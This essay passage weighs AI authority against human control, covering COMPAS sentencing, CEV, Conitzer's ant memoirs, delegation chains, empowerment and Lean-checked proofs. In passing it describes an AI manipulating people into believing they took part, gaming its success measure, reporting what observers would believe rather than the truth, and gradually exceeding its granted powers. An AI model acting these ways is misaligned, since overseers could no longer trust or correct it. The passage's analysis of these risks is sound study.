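In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the trial judge had considered his score from COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending whose developer kept its workings secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider such scores but not to let them determine a sentence, and it required written warnings about the tool's limitations. According to Rost, later research found that COMPAS predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers who had only a few facts about each defendant.

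The court's solution works because judges can sentence people without COMPAS. If a score looks wrong, a judge can ignore it and use her own assessment. With a much better system, a judge who disagreed would be in the same position as Bea on the 23 days when Bea disagrees with the AI. If the judge always deferred, the system would in effect be deciding, but if she overruled it whenever she disagreed, she would usually make the decision worse. So calling an AI an adviser doesn't settle who makes the decision.

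Tasioulas thinks accuracy matters less in sentencing than in medicine. If an AI gives the most accurate cancer diagnosis, patients may not care whether a human was involved. But a defendant could object to a robot judge even if it were less biased than human judges, because it would not be a fellow citizen who shares the burdens of living under the law and has to answer for its decisions. A defendant also needs intelligible reasons for being sent to prison, which a printout of the calculations would not necessarily provide.

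The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that such explanations are owed to the whole political community as well as to the person directly affected. Its reasonably competent members must be able to establish that those with power are using it legitimately and with proper authority, so the powerful must be able to explain their decisions and the computer systems behind them. If the developer of COMPAS had published its formula, lawyers and journalists could have examined it on behalf of defendants who knew no statistics.

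Lazar's requirement rules out trade secrets like the one in *Loomis*, though not everyone has to understand every decision. But if an AI were incomprehensible, the lawyers and journalists would be no more able than the defendant to judge whether it had used its powers fairly. Like a court supervising an AI guardian, they could check only whether it had stayed within those powers. Lazar treats publicity as part of what makes power legitimate, so even an AI with a perfect record would have to explain its decisions.

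### The defence from good results

Instrumentalists think a government's right to rule depends entirely on how good its results are. Arneson, who also rejects an absolute right against paternalism, defends a version of this view. If an AI would govern more justly than any elected parliament, an instrumentalist sees no reason to prefer the parliament, apart from whatever good democracy itself does.

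Some of the public may be sympathetic. Tasioulas cites a poll in which 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some members of parliament with AI. The result may reflect their opinion of politicians more than their views on legitimacy, and being willing to try an AI is different from giving it permanent authority.

Rost calls good results the strongest defence of AI government, but argues that this defence leads to a regress. To know whether the AI governs well, people need an independent way to measure its results. They then need to know whether they are measuring the right things, and the AI may be the only one able to tell them.

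This shows only that people might not know whether the AI was legitimate, not that it would be illegitimate. An instrumentalist can accept that a government's right to rule might be impossible to verify. But people deciding whether to put an AI in charge have to act on what they know. The regress also stops wherever they can judge a result directly, such as whether children are starving. On an instrumentalist view, people would have good evidence that an AI which ended hunger had a right to manage the food supply, but much less evidence that it had a right to redesign their courts.

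Legitimacy can also affect the results. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues point out in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) that people resist, evade or abandon arrangements they consider illegitimate, until the arrangements stop working. An AI concerned only with outcomes would therefore have a reason to let people take part in decisions. But it could have the same reason to manipulate them into thinking they had taken part, and an instrumentalist could object to the manipulation only if it made the results worse.

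### Permanent human control

On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that he wants G20 countries to agree on this principle in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency. He proposed four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage them, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

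Much of Burnham's case is about safety. He warned that AI might soon improve itself in ways people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had briefed him, said there was no reliable proof that current safety methods would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The lack of proof is a good reason for humans to keep control now, but that reason would weaken if someone found such a proof, so it can't by itself explain why humans should *always* keep control.

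Burnham also said that elected governments serving the public should shape AI's future. That is closer to Pettit's argument, which would still apply to an AI that everyone knew to be safe. Another reason not to give up control permanently, even by a unanimous vote, is that the voters would be deciding for everyone born later, who would have no more say than the descendants of the people who set the wild land aside. A delegation that each generation can cancel avoids this problem.

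The first guardrail is hard to apply to the Institutions case because people could step in but couldn't tell whether the AI had gone wrong about fairness. They could refuse to let it decide such matters until someone could explain them, and miss whatever benefits its decisions would have brought. Or they could let it go ahead, keep the power to stop it, and do so when they noticed hunger, fear or broken promises. Either choice keeps humans in control, but only the first ensures they understand what they are approving.

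People could also lose control without deciding to give it up. Rost describes how a legislature might give an AI one task, see it do well, and give it another. In an emergency the AI might exceed its powers, and people might approve afterwards because it had helped. The boundaries between its tasks would also be vague, since water policy affects farming and farming affects trade. A majority could support each step, even if no majority would have voted for the final result. To keep control, people would therefore need to review the AI's powers as a whole from time to time, and to keep enough working institutions of their own to take those powers back.

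## Instructions for an AI that serves people who cannot follow it

People who keep the final say over an AI still have to tell it what to do, which is hard when its best options involve concepts they lack. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer imagines that ants somehow got humans to serve them. He uses ants because people can easily think of options that would never occur to an ant, while nobody can give an example of an option that no human could think of. He writes seven short memoirs by these humans, who follow a different instruction in each.

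Conitzer assumes that the humans obey. He counts them as successful only if they do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, not if they merely look after the ants as a kindly entomologist would. He chose this standard because people who talk about aligning AI with human interests usually expect to keep some control over what it does.

### Bridges, anteaters and a fungus

In Memoir 1, humans do jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters, and never study anything else. They do these jobs much better than ants do. But when a disease strikes, the humans have no idea what it is, and colonies collapse.

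In Memoir 2, they may do as they please, and nothing satisfies them more than killing an anteater near a colony. So they breed anteaters on vast farms, release them beside colonies and spear them, sometimes too late. AI researchers are familiar with systems that score highly on a measure of success while defeating its purpose, but people could have predicted their usual examples. The ants couldn't have predicted the farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards.

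Memoir 3 lets the humans study in their free time, but their work for the ants stays much the same. They identify the fungus that is killing the colonies, but the ants die anyway. Conitzer thinks an AI could end up in the same position if people trained it to copy demonstrated actions, or forbade it to act on theories they couldn't understand.

In Memoir 4, humans may only give the ants information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infection. Conitzer compares this to proposals for an AI that only answers questions. In Memoir 5, humans may act on whatever they know, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from its colony, but they can't use an antifungal, so the fungus still spreads.

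In Memoir 6, they may do anything that leaves the ants' sacred concepts alone, above all the Ant Hill. They guard against new diseases and meteorites, fill Mars with laboratories, and spread across the galaxy to keep the ants safe on one planet. The ants know nothing about this. They can never live on another planet, even if they would have liked to, because that would mean changing the ant hills.

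The fungus is the ants' version of the Medicine case. Ants can presumably tell a thriving colony from a dying one, so they could recognise a cure by its results. Memoirs 3 to 5 restrict the humans to actions or explanations that ants can follow, and the ants die because of it. Limiting an AI to methods people understand would likewise keep people from getting the cure in the Medicine case.

Protecting certain outcomes and leaving the AI free to choose its methods works much better for medicine than in the Institutions case. If people declare their courts and property rules sacred, the AI can never improve them, and if they don't, the instruction places no limit on what the AI does to them. Conitzer also doubts that anyone could neatly separate what an AI may change from what it may not.

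### The council that guesses

The narrator of Memoir 7 is an engineer who builds spaceships for ants. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It stopped asking them long ago and now interprets their behaviour. Before it moved on to quantum mechanics, the council concluded, after some controversy, that ants would probably like a few ants to travel at close to the speed of light. Time would pass more slowly for the travellers, so they could watch other colonies develop at high speed.

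This instruction allows almost anything, including an antifungal and new kinds of ant hill. Its weakness is that the ants can't correct the council. Conitzer also doubts that the council's question has a meaning, because to understand such possibilities "the ants would have to be different from what they are". New York's highest court had a similar doubt about asking what a man with a mental age of eighteen months would want if he were competent. If the council simply maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own theory of what is good for ants rather than on anything the ants wanted.

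Conitzer's doubt is much stronger for some of the council's questions than for others. Ants already work to keep their colonies alive, so the council only has to add a fact about a fungus to conclude that they would want the antifungal. But nothing ants do indicates whether they would enjoy relativistic travel, so two equally well-informed councils could give opposite answers, and no observation of ants would show which was right. Similarly, an AI could have good grounds for a judgment about Ana's infection but no evidence about which incomprehensible principle of fairness she would choose.

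Conitzer thinks a lot depends on moral realism, the view that there are facts about what is right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligent AI might discover them, and people might feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it. But he points out that the right thing might be to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with lizards. An AI that did this would not be serving people, even if it were acting rightly.

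### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed giving an AI roughly the council's job. It begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not really help him. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is to take box A, from his *volition*, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts.

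Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and along the way he could become many different people who would probably write different AIs. But some of his present wishes apply. He wouldn't want an AI to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a solar system or a paperclip is. This is a good reply to part of Conitzer's doubt, because people can have clear objections to things they have no concept of, if those things would destroy what they care about.

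Yudkowsky's proposal applies this idea to humanity as a whole. The AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wanted to be, and had "grown up farther together". It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. The strength and clarity of a wish would matter along with the number of people who held it, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

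He describes three ways an extrapolated wish can be unreliable. *Spread* means nobody can predict what the person would want, and *muddle* means her wishes contradict each other. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to her as she is now. At short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At medium distance, she would need a long education first, and at long distance, she would find her own extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

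Yudkowsky thinks distance should weaken a reason to do something much faster than a reason not to. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp. That may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably is a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecake.

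The benefit in the Unseen benefit case is much like the cheesecake. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the AI would need very strong grounds to create the benefit, but weaker grounds to protect it if it already existed. In the Institutions case, the rule would count against reorganising society for reasons people cannot understand, but it would let the AI block reforms that people would come to regret.

But an AI can steer people by vetoing options. If a society is choosing among ten constitutions and the AI vetoes nine, it has in effect chosen the tenth. The rule would therefore have to limit how much the vetoes together determine the outcome, as well as require a strong enough case for each veto.

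Yudkowsky revised his view within two days of writing the essay, and kept the revision in the published version. He had confused a good world to live in with a good *initial dynamic*, the procedure an AI would start from. The initial dynamic would ask humanity what it wanted, and the answer might be a different procedure or no AI at all. He now thought rules like the one about cheesecake belonged in the initial dynamic only if they didn't make it too hard to improve. Being able to change the procedure lets people correct the programmers' mistakes, but extrapolated selves whom nobody today can understand might also vote to remove the rule that limits their influence.

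He also imagined a world very unlike the Institutions case, in which the AI would set a few background rules rather than optimise every detail of people's lives, and people could learn all the rules in a reasonable time. He thought such a world would be easier to understand than any modern legal system. But this was part of his picture of a good place to live, so humanity's extrapolated wishes could overrule it too.

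The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal, which are that it would be extremely difficult to build and that people's values might not converge. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open where humanity's future choices were unpredictable, and to stop safely if people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate. These safeguards are sensible, but people disagree about fairness more than about health, so the AI might do least for them in the Institutions case. The doubts about whether a fully informed self can speak for the actual person also apply here, and they are strongest when that self is very different from the person.

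### Handing over to tomorrow's self

Another approach avoids asking today's people about the distant future. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) mainly discusses how to get an AI to report honestly what it knows. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault by methods too complicated for the diamond's owner to follow. The camera may still show a diamond after a thief has taken it and tampered with the picture. The AI can predict what the camera will show, so in some sense it knows about the tampering, and the owner would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

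People could train it on cases where they know the answer. But two systems could pass that training equally well, one that reports what is true and one that reports what a human watching the camera would believe. They differ only when the human is fooled, which is when the owner most needs the truth. Paul Christiano and his colleagues did not solve this problem. In an appendix they ask what people could do if someone solved a limited version of it, so that an AI gave honest answers to questions people already understand, such as whether the diamond is still there. Applied to Bea, their proposal would work like this:

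1. The AI considers various plans, each leading to a different possible Bea tomorrow. In one she has missed a meal, and in another she has eaten. Bea asks the AI about each of them.
2. She chooses the one she would most trust to make the next choice. She doesn't have to judge the distant future, only whether that version of her has been safe and well for a day.
3. Tomorrow's Bea chooses among possible versions of herself for the following day. She doesn't exist yet, so the AI predicts what she would choose.
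4. This repeats many times. Later Beas have had time to learn, and may have views on matters that today's Bea has no concepts for. Any of them can also hand over to another person or to a machine.
5. The AI chooses what to do today by predicting how much the last person in the chain would like the result.

The AI doesn't have to predict that person's opinions in detail. It mainly has to keep Bea safe and save enough resources and influence for later Beas to use once they know what they want. Paul Christiano and colleagues assume that this is feasible, that people are basically reasonable, and that it is acceptable for an AI to mostly wait for them to make up their minds.

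The chain seems to avoid Conitzer's objection to the council, because each person judges someone only slightly different from herself and nobody has to imagine an ant that understands relativity. But Conitzer assumes that brains stay roughly as they are, and on that assumption the chain can reach only what some human could learn. He allows that this might be nearly everything, if AI is only a little beyond what a talented person could grasp after a lifetime's study. He sees no reason for confidence about that, and notes that people still have little intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century. To reach an idea beyond every human brain, the chain must eventually include a machine or a radically altered human, and Bea would have to judge whether such a different mind could still speak for her.

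Small errors also accumulate. Suppose each handover has a 99% chance of going well and mistakes are permanent. After 100 handovers, the chance that nothing has gone wrong is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At one handover a day, there are about 36,500 in a century. To have a 90% chance of getting through all of them without a serious mistake, the chance of one at each handover could be no more than about 1 in 350,000.

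The outlook is much better if later people can correct mistakes. Suppose an on-course chain has a 1% chance of going off course at each handover, and an off-course chain has a 9% chance of returning. In the long run, the chain will be on course 90% of the time. It therefore matters a great deal whether a mistake leaves people able to notice and reverse it.

Paul Christiano and colleagues consider the risk reasonable and essentially unavoidable. People's choices each day already affect who they will be tomorrow, and anyone who hopes to become wiser relies on the same "bucket brigade". But in ordinary life, Bea can also learn from neighbours whose lives went differently. If one AI predicted everyone's choices and made the same error about all of them, she could not discover the error by looking at anyone's life.

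In the Decline case, each delegate in the chain understands slightly less than the one before. If people lose 0.1% of their remaining understanding each day, they will keep 69% of it after a year and less than 3% after ten years. Yet each day's Bea is so like the previous day's that she looks like a good delegate. To notice the decline, people would have to compare each new delegate with much earlier ones as well as with yesterday's.

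A day's comparison can also miss manipulation. Suppose Bea watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer designed to make her devote her life to paperclips five years later. Nothing looks wrong the next day. Paul Christiano and colleagues suggest considering all the advertisements she might have watched instead. If nearly all the resulting Beas think a life of paperclips is a bad idea, the AI should discount the one who wants it, even if no one understands how the advertisement works.

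They give a counterexample to their own suggestion. Humans need a particular kind of air to think clearly. If the AI imagined people breathing many different atmospheres, most of them might slowly go mad, and madness would then count as the normal result. So the AI would also have to give extra weight to conditions similar to the ones humans are adapted to. The approach still needs a lot of work.

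Later discussion of the proposal has emphasised that people should judge a future before it happens, because an AI that sought their approval afterwards would have a reason to manipulate them, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. But the stranger a future is, the more tempted people are to judge it by how happy its inhabitants seem, which would again reward the AI for manipulation. People in a bad future might also hesitate to say that it should never have happened, since they might not exist in a better one.

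### Keeping options open

Yudkowsky's proposal and the delegation chain both rely on the AI to keep people's options open until they can decide. The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv gave one mathematical definition of this in 2005, which they called *empowerment*:

E = max I(A; S), taken over all probability distributions p(A)

Here A is what a person does, S is what she later perceives, and I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, which measures in bits how much knowing her actions reduces our uncertainty about what she will perceive. Her empowerment is the highest I(A; S) she could reach by varying how she acts. It is zero if her actions make no difference to what she perceives. If each action reliably leads to a different outcome, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes. Bea has 3 bits of empowerment if she can reach eight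 outcomes, and 4 bits if the AI builds a bridge that lets her reach sixteen.

An AI could try to increase Bea's empowerment without knowing what she wants. This goal would rule out keeping her permanently drowsy on a pleasant drug, because she could affect very little in that state.

But an option she can't understand is of little use to her. Suppose the AI replaces Bea's eight labelled doors with 1,024 unlabelled buttons, each with a different effect that she can perceive. Her empowerment rises from 3 bits to 10, yet she can now get what she wants only by luck. The formula measures how much her choice affects what happens, whether or not she can predict the effect. In the Institutions case, an AI that maximised empowerment might offer people a thousand constitutions when they couldn't predict what life under any of them would be like.

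Recent proposals come closer to measuring usable power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, presents an objective for AI that considers a wide variety of possible human goals, allows for people's limited rationality and favours a more equal distribution of power. If an AI counts how likely Bea is to reach each goal given what she understands, the unlabelled buttons add very little to her measured power. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), by Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and Max Kleiman-Weiner, uses simulations to show that an assistant that empowers one person can reduce another's influence, so it also matters whose options the AI keeps open. The Manchester Compact that Burnham proposed in 2026 would protect human power by political agreement instead of a formula.

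Options that nobody understands yet can still be worth keeping. A six-year-old doesn't know what an engineering degree is, but her parents do her a favour by not ruling it out. Similarly, an AI might keep a possible reform available because someone further along the chain may be able to judge it. If no human could ever judge it, the reform isn't an option for anyone in the chain. And if the reform really is better, waiting means that people who die before anyone understands it never benefit. In the Medicine case there is no need to wait, since a sick woman already knows she wants to be well.

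### Checking a result without following it

People can sometimes be sure that an AI has given them what they asked for even if they can't follow how. For example, on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s.

The conjecture is about two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the *determinant* is *ad* − *bc* and the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20-by-20 table, each formula involves about 2.4 quintillion products. A shortcut computes the determinant in only a few thousand steps. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proof rules out a comparable shortcut for the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications the permanent needs grows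 faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

A patient reader can understand that statement without following any of the proof. Anthropic's proof fills a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Anthropic released it before any human mathematician had checked it, according to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. Mathematicians can still rely on it because a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that this certifies the proofs well beyond what a mathematics journal would normally require. Lean can do this for very long proofs too, and has also checked the enormous proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

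Lean's kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what people intended. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, warns that Lean might verify a different theorem from the one people had in mind. For example, if a mistake in a definition meant that nothing counted as a valid calculation, the statement that no valid calculation finds the permanent of a matrix quickly would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* therefore teaches students to examine what the machine has verified.

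One safeguard is for people to write the statement themselves. Comparator, a tool in Lean's package directory, takes one file containing the statement and another containing the proof. It guarantees that the proof establishes that exact statement, uses only permitted assumptions and passes the kernel's check. People then have to understand only the first file. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that checking a mathematical theorem of a few lines against its intended meaning is not too much work, but that checking a full cryptographic protocol can mean auditing a thousand lines.

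In the Medicine case, people can write down what they want as something like a short theorem, for example that patients who get the injection are more likely to be alive and free of symptoms five years later than patients who don't. A randomised trial can test that claim even if nobody knows how the injection works, but not with the certainty of a proof. If 1,000 patients get the injection and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. The claim may also leave out something people care about, such as whether the patients can still have children. But people understand what that means, so they can add it.

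In the Institutions case, people can write some of the list, such as the requirements that nobody goes hungry and that courts settle disputes within a month. They can even test some kinds of fairness. Suppose the AI divides land among 100 households by a method nobody can follow, and promises that no household would prefer another's plot to its own. Each household can check this by comparing its plot with the other 99.

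People can't write the requirement that the whole order be fair in the sense that only the AI grasps. The AI could write it for them, as a condition F with a definition no human could follow, and prove that the new order satisfies F. People would then know that the order satisfied F, but not whether F was fairness or just something the AI had called fairness. A second proof, that F is the right condition, would need a statement of what makes a condition right, and people couldn't write that either.

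Mathematicians also have to decide which statements are worth proving. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) argues that asking what will happen to mathematics makes mathematicians spectators, and that they should ask what they want to happen. People in the Institutions case can ask the same about the requirements they understand. They could let the AI use any method to meet those requirements, but not permit changes whose only justification is F.

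People in the Unseen benefit case have nothing to write down, but those in the Decline case once wrote down exactly what they wanted. A machine could keep confirming that the AI was providing it long after anyone could read the statement. People who expect to lose their understanding would therefore benefit from including requirements about hunger, pain and the freedom to leave, which they will probably still be able to check themselves.
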